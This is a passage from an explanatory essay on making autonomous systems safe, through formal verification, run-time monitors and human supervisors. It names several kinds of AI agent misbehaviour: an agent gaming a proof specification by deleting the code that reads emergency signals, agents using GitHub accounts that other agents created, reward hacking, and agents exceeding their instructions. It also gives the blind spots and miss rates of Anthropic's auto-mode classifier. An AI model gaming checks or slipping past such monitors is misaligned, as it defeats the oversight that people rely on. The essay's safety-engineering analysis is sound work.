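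### Searching every state

Model checking is the most automatic kind of formal verification. It needs a property written in logic and a model of the system's possible states and the transitions between them. A program then searches every state the system can reach for one that violates the property.

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the delivery robot must never enter a corridor while the emergency signal there is on, so that it can't block a resuscitation team. In logic, the rule is

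$$\Box(\mathit{signal}\Rightarrow\neg\mathit{enter})$$

The box means "always", the arrow means "if ... then", and the hooked sign means "not".

A small model is enough to check this. The robot arrives at the corridor, reads the signal, stores the result, and drives in if the result was "clear". The signal can come on at any moment. Four yes-or-no facts describe each state, so there are at most 16 states: whether the signal is on, whether the robot has read it, whether it stored "clear", and whether it is entering. Starting from the robot's arrival, the program works out every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, until it finds a violation or has no new states left.

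The model checker soon finds a violation. The signal is off, the robot reads it and stores "clear", an emergency begins, and the robot enters. The checker prints this sequence as a counterexample, so the engineer can see what went wrong. Ordinary testing could easily miss this violation, because the emergency has to begin in the fraction of a second between the robot reading the signal and moving.

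Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Forty such facts allow $2^{40}$ states, or about 1.1 trillion, the same as the number of 20-step move sequences counted earlier. Modern tools can search many states at once, but designers still have to leave most details out of the model. The model above can leave out the map and the route because the robot goes through the same steps at each corridor, whatever route the planner chooses. One check of this rule therefore covers every route.

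### What the robot believes and what is true

In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed a way to use model checking on systems that make their own decisions. They put the high-level choices in a small program, called a rational agent, separate from the steering and the hardware. "Rational" means that the program has explicit reasons for what it does. It keeps lists of beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), goals, and intentions (the goals it is now pursuing), connected by rules. For the hospital robot, one rule might be to wait and alert the pharmacy if the goal is to deliver and the beliefs include an emergency ahead.

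Fisher and his colleagues check the agent program itself instead of a separate model of it. Their tool runs the program along every possible path, and whenever a sensor might or might not report something, the tool follows both branches. They can therefore check the agent's choices without predicting how the world will behave. With $B$ for "the agent believes", the corridor rule becomes

$$\Box(B\,\mathit{signal}\Rightarrow\neg\mathit{enter})$$

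The robot in the example passes this check. When it drove into the corridor, its stored belief was "clear", so it never entered while believing there was an emergency. The same 16 states thus violate the rule about the signal and satisfy the rule about the belief. To get from one to the other, engineers need a further premise:

$$\Box(\mathit{signal}\Rightarrow B\,\mathit{signal})$$

This premise concerns the receiver, the radio link and the delay between them, and engineers have to establish it by other means. This is a smaller job than testing the whole robot. A technician could run 30,000 test alarms on a bench, and if the receiver missed none, it would follow from the rule of three that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. The hospital would also have to allow the robot a moment to respond, because no receiver reacts instantly.

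Fisher and his colleagues reasonably stop at beliefs, because nobody can model the real world precisely. They also point out that we judge people similarly, by whether they made a competent decision with the information they had. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can inspect an agent's intentions in detail.

Many accidents begin with a wrong belief. The Cruise robotaxi pulled over because it had misclassified its collision, and checking its choices against its beliefs would not have revealed the error. When a neural network produces the beliefs, this kind of verification gives strong assurance about how the system chooses, but the network may be more likely to fail.

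Verification finds real mistakes. In one example, the researchers tried to prove that a satellite knocked off its path would eventually return to it. The proof failed because a request to move elsewhere could arrive during the recovery, and the satellite would then try to go to two places at once. In another, they verified an unmanned aircraft's agent against three of the British Rules of the Air. One rule requires aircraft meeting head-on to turn right, and another requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Read literally, these rules conflict when two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, and the researchers note that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules.

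### What does not scale

In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that an agent's high-level rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but that the proof methods "do not scale so well". He thought verifying a very large agent would probably be infeasible, so he aimed to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped that a good logical language could reduce 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

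To keep the agent small, designers have to leave a lot outside it. Fisher put the planning components in separate modules, and the agent only chose between the plans they produced. In the hospital, the verified agent would choose between the main corridor and the back one, but the planner that worked out both routes turn by turn would remain unverified. Most of the robot's action selection happens in that planner. The 2013 work also did not cover learning agents in detail.

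Fisher also wanted to verify properties that combine beliefs with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a robot, when asked something, will believe that it has received the request and intend to answer within 30 seconds. At the time, his group could verify beliefs and probabilities separately, but was still working on combining them.

One alternative is to describe reasoning and physical motion in a single model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), a follow-up from the same group, warns that verification of such models tends to scale badly as the reasoning grows more complex. Later work has mostly split the verification into parts. In 2017 Kamali, Dennis and colleagues studied platoons of vehicles that drive close together. They checked the decision-making agent with the group's own tool, but that tool could not handle the full system,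 so they used a second one to check the timing of the whole platoon. *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 book by Dennis and Fisher, collects further case studies and extends the approach beyond the agent.

### Proofs about motion

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can check them one at a time. Engineers call a machine that combines step-by-step decisions with continuous motion a hybrid system. The best-known tool for proving things about such systems is probably KeYmaera X, which André Platzer's group developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In its logic, a safety claim looks roughly like this:

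$$\mathit{start}\Rightarrow[(\mathit{decide};\,\mathit{move})^{*}]\;\mathit{safe}$$

The star means the robot decides and moves any number of times, and the square brackets mean that "safe" must hold however those steps turn out.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For the delivery robot, the invariant is that it always has room to stop. Let $v$ be its speed, $b$ its braking rate, $\tau$ the time between decisions and $V$ the fastest a person might walk towards it. The robot may continue at its present speed only if its distance from the nearest person satisfies

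$$d>v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}+V\left(\tau+\frac{v}{b}\right)$$

The gap the robot needs between itself and a person is the sum of three distances: how far the robot travels before it can decide again, how far it travels while braking, and how far the person could come towards it in the meantime. For a robot that moves at one metre a second, brakes at one metre per second squared and makes ten decisions a second, near a person walking at 1.5 metres a second, the total is 2.25 metres. If the robot always brakes when the gap is smaller than this, it will stop before anyone reaches it, whatever route it takes and however long it runs. The proof does not rule out all contact, because someone could still walk into the stationary robot.

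The proof holds only if its assumed numbers are correct. A child running at three metres a second raises the required distance to 3.9 metres. With the 180-millisecond delay of Negri's enlarged warehouse fleet, the robot would need 2.45 metres. A robot that still used 2.25 metres would no longer be covered by the proof, even though its software had not changed. Engineers can derive run-time monitors from such proofs to detect when an assumption has failed.

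Platzer's group has also applied the method to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that was then under development. They proved which advice would keep two aircraft apart in their model, compared it with the system's actual advice, and found that the two conflicted in some situations.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no readable rules, but after training it is a fixed calculation, so a program can work out limits on its output. The usual method starts with a range for each input and calculates the resulting ranges through the network. Suppose one unit calculates $2x_1-x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If a robot brakes whenever the result is above zero, it will brake for every input in those ranges.

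The ranges tend to become too wide as the calculation proceeds. For example, $x-x$ is always zero, but if $x$ is between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Better tools keep track of how the numbers are related and split difficult problems into smaller cases, which takes more computing time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, VGG16. VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows the tool's results on VGG16 and four other kinds of network.

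| Network | Parameters | What each check covers | Winning tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space | 6 proved, 6 violated |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | About 4,000 | A region around rewordings of one sentence | 418 proved, 662 violated |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | Turn advice for ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 proved, 47 violated |
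| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to every pixel of one image | 123 proved, 77 unsolved |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels of one image | 18 proved |

Each VGG16 proof shows only that a limited change to one photograph cannot change its label, and guarantees nothing about any other photograph. The controller proofs cover every state in a bounded space, which is much closer to what a safety engineer needs, but those networks are tiny. The type of network also matters. Vision transformers, whose design resembles that of language models, were hard to verify even at a two-thousandth of VGG16's size. One lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but it gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, and the transformer benchmark contains few violated properties that would expose a mistake.

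Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, produced at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

Even for networks trained to be easy to verify, what can be proved is limited. One of the better image classifiers of this kind labelled about 84% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the label was right and would stay right under very small changes to the image.

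These methods are far from working on language-model agents. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that processes those numbers. A bigger obstacle than size may be that nobody knows how to express "does not sabotage the user's project" as a range of outputs.

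### Safe systems that help build freer ones

In 2013 Omohundro proposed starting with systems limited enough to verify, then using them to build less limited ones and to prove that those were safe too. He did not expect anyone to prove a powerful, unrestricted system safe straight away. He compared his approach to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete, so builders support it with a wooden frame and remove the frame once the arch can stand.

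The first proofs would show that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably in specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that preserve these limits. These constraints are a sensible place to start because they mostly concern the computer instead of the outside world. They would also block the drives that worry Omohundro, since a system that can use only listed resources can't acquire more. In the UK tests of Mythos 5, a proven limit on resources could have stopped the agents from using GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

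Omohundro recognised that such proofs can give only probabilistic guarantees about physical systems, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", he wrote, and a system with a reason to break its constraints would look for places where the model is wrong. Researchers had recently shown, for example, how one virtual machine could steal a decryption key from a supposedly separate one on the same computer by using traces left in a shared memory cache. He therefore wanted systems whose own goals favoured obeying the constraints, in addition to the external proof.

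The later stages of the plan are much vaguer. Early systems are supposed to model human values and help prove that their successors can safely operate in the open world. Somebody would still have to define "safely" for that setting, which the plan does not do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Omohundro and 16 other researchers later broadened the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposes that developers of dangerous AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

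For the hospital robot, the world model might cover brakes, walking speeds and alarm delays, and the specification might require that the robot block a resuscitation team on at most one in a million trips. Dalrymple and colleagues grade both parts by how much safety they would provide. For world models, they put a learned simulator that nobody can inspect at Level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully audited at Level 3. For specifications, they put hand-written rules about limited properties at Level 3, while Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.

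People are the hardest part of the world to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a wide set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. The stopping formula already does this, since it covers a person moving in any direction at any speed up to $V$. This makes the robot more cautious. To allow for the running child, it must keep 3.9 metres away or slow down, and even at 0.3 metres a second it would need about 1.3 metres.

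### Is the world too complicated?

One objection is that the proof is easier than modeling the world and writing down what people want, which someone still has to do. Both tasks may be impossible for a system that works outside a controlled environment.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

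$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A proof about a system's choices applies only while its model of the surroundings is correct, and the probability of that falls quickly over time. Suppose the model of a hospital ward is wrong for one second in a million. Over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds, the probability that the model stays correct is about 97%, so the proof might not apply on roughly one shift in 35. Most of those shifts would pass without harm, but the proof couldn't show that. For an aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need equally strong evidence that the model is correct, and collecting it by direct observation would take three billion hours.

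They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker because an AI's knowledge of the world may be spread across billions of parameters that no human can audit. A plan can also succeed with a world model that is only usually right, but a guarantee has to cover rare cases too.

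The best reply from supporters of formal proof is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes them explicit. This helps when software changes. Road miles driven with an old release are weak evidence about the safety of a new one. But if engineers prove the new release safe in the same world model, they can still use their evidence about walking speeds and brakes, unless the new software takes the robot into situations where nobody has checked the model.

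How hard it is to write a specification depends on the job. Control engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay inside a region or that two robots must not collide. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but engineers would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. A language model has no list of beliefs to read, unlike Fisher's agent. Simpler substitutes for "harm" are often available, but like any incomplete goal, they can leave out something that matters.

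### The British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that frontier AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

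In November 2025 the programme abandoned its plan to pay for specialised AI development. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, says in her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

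According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has also shifted the programme away from physical control systems, at least for now. It cancelled a second round of funding for them and made cybersecurity the main application. A call for teams to build verified security-critical components, or try to break them, closed on 1 July 2026. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

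ARIA attributes this change to the urgency of defending against AI-assisted attacks, and does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. The objection about world models is nevertheless weakest for software, because a program's behaviour on a computer is much easier to describe exactly than a hospital corridor. There is also a precedent in seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, which Ammann notes held up under sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

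### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, proofs about real software took an enormous amount of work. The original verification of seL4, published in 2009, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced the labour. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

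Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote these proofs, because a small program checks every step and people can check that program by hand. Dalrymple adds that proofs are harder to reward-hack than tests, because hard-coding answers to a few test cases doesn't help when the code has to be correct in every case.

AI can also build the verification tools themselves. Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent two months using Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the neural-network competition. On the main track, Vibecheck scored within 3% of the winner and gave no incorrect answers.

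Fisher's complaint about cost is therefore becoming much weaker where the cost is mainly human labour. Searching trillions of states still takes computing time, though agents can help by finding simpler models and useful invariants. With less labour needed, engineers could also verify far more than a small decision-making agent, including the route planner and the software that handles alarms.

Proving that a hospital robot will act correctly differs from proving a mathematical theorem because no hospital has an agreed statement of everything its robot must do. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2.

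An agent can exploit a badly chosen statement just as it can exploit a badly written test. Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent for robot software with a proof that the robot never enters a corridor when it believes there is an emergency. The agent could delete the code that reads the emergency signal. The robot would then never believe there was an emergency, and the proof would still be valid. Requiring the robot to register every signal would close this loophole, but the agent could satisfy both requirements with a robot that never leaves the pharmacy. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Her programme is funding tools to help them search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

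The Ariane 5 explosion shows how much a proof can depend on its assumptions. The rocket reused software from Ariane 4, whose engineers had correctly reasoned that one number would always fit in 16 bits on that rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, which made the number too large. A modern tool could easily check whether the number fits, but a proof based on Ariane 4's flight path would have confirmed the engineers' reasoning. A proof could have prevented the accident only if somebody had based it on Ariane 5's flight path instead.

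## Can monitors and human supervisors keep it safe while it runs?

A run-time monitor checks each action a route planner chooses before the vehicle carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that would lead to danger. Engineers can use one even if nobody can prove that the planner always chooses safely. They then have to verify only the monitor and whatever takes over from the planner. A person can also act as the monitor, but people do this job less reliably than many safety plans assume.

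### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known design of this kind is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a switch that selects between them. In the hospital's planning robot, the capable controller is the route planner and the simple one only applies the brakes.

The switch has to act while braking can still prevent the accident. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres a second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and takes 0.2 seconds to start braking. The distance it needs is

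$$2\times0.2+\frac{2^2}{2\times1}=2.4\text{ metres}$$

If a bed is 2.3 metres ahead, the robot hasn't hit it yet but can no longer stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall.

The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks. With ten checks a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next one, so it should brake at 2.6 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method. Engineers find all the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, then shrink that set by the most the system can change in one time step.

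This calculation doesn't depend on how the planner works. If the hospital replaced the planner with a neural network, the stopping distance would still be 2.4 metres. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification whenever the main controller changes, which is a great advantage for software that changes every few months.

The drawback is that the robot may keep stopping, because somebody on a crowded ward will nearly always be within 2.6 metres of it. The hospital would probably do better to halve the robot's speed, which reduces the stopping distance to 0.7 metres.

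### How well monitors have worked

The monitor with the best record supervises human pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly calculates the path an F-16 would take if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system takes control and flies the maneuver. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

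The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a separate 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The results led to the criterion that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

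False alarms add up because monitors check so often. If the hospital robot's monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the robot will brake for no reason about every 17 minutes.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than most monitors, because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Monitors for learned controllers have a much shorter record. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a simplex system on an outdoor robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The monitor predicted the robot's movement in steps of 0.05 seconds and switched controllers if the robot was about to leave the region from which it could recover.

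In an idealised simulation, a monitor that looked one step ahead prevented every violation. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults on the real robot, a one-step monitor let it stray by up to 11.4 metres. Looking ten steps ahead still allowed a few violations, and only looking 15 steps ahead (0.75 seconds) prevented them all. The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors, so its guarantee did not hold for the real robot.

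Jäger and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate a human driver and let it drive the robot. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Each check took only 0.028 milliseconds on average. The results suggest that a learned controller can drive most of the time without the monitor intervening, but three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

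Monitors can also take over gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In five flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system passed all 14 tests, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay. By the rule of three, 14 passes are compatible with a failure rate of around one in five.

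### Shields for systems that learn

A system that trains by reinforcement learning may try dangerous actions while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts shielding to this setting by using a monitor, called a shield, during training as well as in use. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

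To build a shield, engineers write a safety rule in logic and make a rough model of the surroundings. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state where all actions could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a marked state.

Suppose the delivery robot is four floor squares from a staircase and moving at two squares per step. At each step, it can raise its speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one before moving. If it speeds up to three, it will end the step one square short of the stairs. But the slowest it can then go is two squares per step, so it will fall. The shield therefore blocks speeding up now and leaves the other two options open.

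A shield that blocked every action with any risk might leave a robot unable to move, so many shields allow a small probability of harm. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates the best chance of staying safe for the next few steps after each possible action, and blocks the action if that chance is too low. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with risk limits of one in 100 and one in 1,000. Even the stricter limit can be too loose for a system that often operates close to it. A robot that took 1,000 independent risks of one in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of at least one accident.

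Shields can also interfere with the task. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), an agent trained with a shield broke safety limits about 0.2% of the time, compared with just under 5% for one trained without, but it used more fuel. Its remaining violations occurred when the limits conflicted. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a shield enforced speed limits on a network that had not learned them, but the agent then failed to inspect every point.

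### Safe distances in traffic

A car can't guarantee that nobody will hit it. Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, instead aims to guarantee that an automated car never causes a crash. It turns ordinary ideas about careful driving into formulas that a monitor can check. When one car follows another, the minimum gap is

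$$d=v\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{w^2}{2B}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v$ is the speed of the car behind, $w$ is the speed of the car in front, and $\rho$ is the reaction time. The car behind might accelerate at up to $a$ before it reacts, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The car in front might brake as hard as $B$.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap then has to be about 40 metres. If engineers assume that the rear car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls to 22 metres. The formula is exact, but its results depend on the values that people choose. If they choose values for the worst case, the car will leave a gap large enough that other drivers keep moving into it.

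Under the rules, a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible for doing so, but the automated car must still restore the gap. Other rules cover right of way and people who may be hidden from view. A car that follows all the rules can still be in a fatal crash if someone hits it from behind, as a motorcyclist did to a Waymo in Tempe.

### What a monitor needs

Aviation already has a standard for run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is meant mainly for drones whose software, such as machine learning, doesn't fit the usual certification methods. ASTM requires a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Designers must also work out where the protection applies:

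$$D=\left(\bigcup_i R_i\right)\cap\left(\bigcup_j M_j\right)$$

$R_i$ is the set of situations in which recovery function $i$ works, and $M_j$ is the set in which monitor $j$ can detect trouble. The system is protected only in $D$, the set of situations in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. If the hospital robot's sensor can't detect people behind glass doors and its brakes don't hold on a wet ramp, both places lie outside $D$. ASTM requires designers to use the system only inside $D$, and advises them not to use a monitor to compensate for a badly designed main system.

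A monitor must be able to detect the danger. A monitor that measured only the distance to obstacles would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed construction zones, because a closed lane can be empty. A monitor also checks only for hazards that somebody has specified, so it won't stop the delivery robot from waking patients unless somebody has listed noise as a hazard.

The fallback has to be safe wherever the system is. Stopping works in an empty corridor, but it can be dangerous on a freeway, and a robot that stops in a doorway may block a resuscitation team. Cruise's robotaxi was performing a common fallback, pulling over, when it dragged a pedestrian. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as the fallback.

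The monitor must also not fail from the same causes as the main system. Suppose the robot's planner makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those choices. If the failures are independent, a dangerous choice gets through once in 10 million hours. If 5% of the dangerous choices come from a dirty sensor that both components use, and the monitor misses all of these, a dangerous choice gets through about once in 200,000 hours, or 50 times as often.

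*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simplex guarantee holds only if the switch and the simple controller run correctly in every control cycle. Engineers can look for failures by having each component send a regular "heartbeat" signal and by rejecting impossible sensor readings. Auto GCAS has to stay off when the systems it relies on fail, because otherwise it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. MCAS, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

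Simple monitors are good candidates for formal proof, but a good backup controller may be too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In its case study, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

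### Monitoring software agents

A safe state is harder to define for an AI agent than for a robot. Stopping between two actions is usually harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither database. If the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, no fallback can undo that. But most of an agent's actions, unlike a car's, can wait a few seconds to be checked.

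The simplest check is to ask the user for approval, as Claude Code does by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The 93% alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. The share of dangerous requests that users approve would be better evidence.

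A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, for example to one folder with no internet access. These limits don't depend on anyone's attention or on the agent's judgement. But someone has to configure each new capability, and many useful tasks need network access, which weakens the isolation.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with automatic ones. The agent can read files without a check, and can also freely edit files within the project, where the user can review changes later. A classifier, which is another Claude model, judges riskier actions such as running commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't read web pages or files the agent has opened, since these may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans those and warns the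 agent about suspicious content.

The classifier has two stages. A quick one errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged.

| Test | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

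The slower stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full system would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, and miss the other two. A needless block does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

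The 17% is the most important figure and the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases were also limited to actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

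Auto mode also lacks the simplex architecture's main strength, a monitor simple enough to verify. Its classifier is a large neural network, so nobody can prove what it will block, and it may share blind spots with the Claude model it checks. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an improvement on running without approvals, but not as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Is a person who can intervene enough?

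A human supervisor, like any other monitor, must notice the danger, respond in time and have a safe action available. In the F-16 incident, the student's instructor noticed the danger from another aircraft and radioed him three times to recover, but had no way to control the student's aircraft.

People notice less when they think a machine is monitoring for them. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found over-reliance among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. David Atkinson told Muehlhauser that in many uses of autonomous systems, excessive trust is a bigger problem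 than mistrust.

A supervisor who does notice may still be too slow. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 30 metres a second covers about 80 metres in that time. Some drivers take much longer than the average. When Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. If a person with a 2.7-second reaction time had to brake the delivery robot, the robot would need 7.4 metres to stop instead of 2.4.

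Most of those drivers received an alert, which real supervisors may not. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to predict her path, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. That left the distracted driver as the last safeguard, when an independent monitor might have helped.

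Remote supervisors can also receive too many requests at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars could handle such junctions but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a spike in requests had delayed the replies. One person can easily supervise 20 cars if each needs a minute of help per hour at a different time, but if all 20 need help at once, the last one waits 19 minutes.

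Having a person who can intervene is not enough when danger develops within seconds or when one event affects many systems at once. People are more useful for slow decisions with serious consequences, such as whether an agent may delete a company's records, provided they get few enough requests to read each one. They can also recognise problems that the specification doesn't cover.

Companies could measure how well their supervisors do this. Airports already test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A company could mix fake requests that look dangerous but are harmless, such as one to delete a dummy backup, into the requests its staff review. If staff approved 30 out of 100 fake requests, their miss rate would be nearly twice the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, though the comparison would be fair only if the requests were equally hard to judge.

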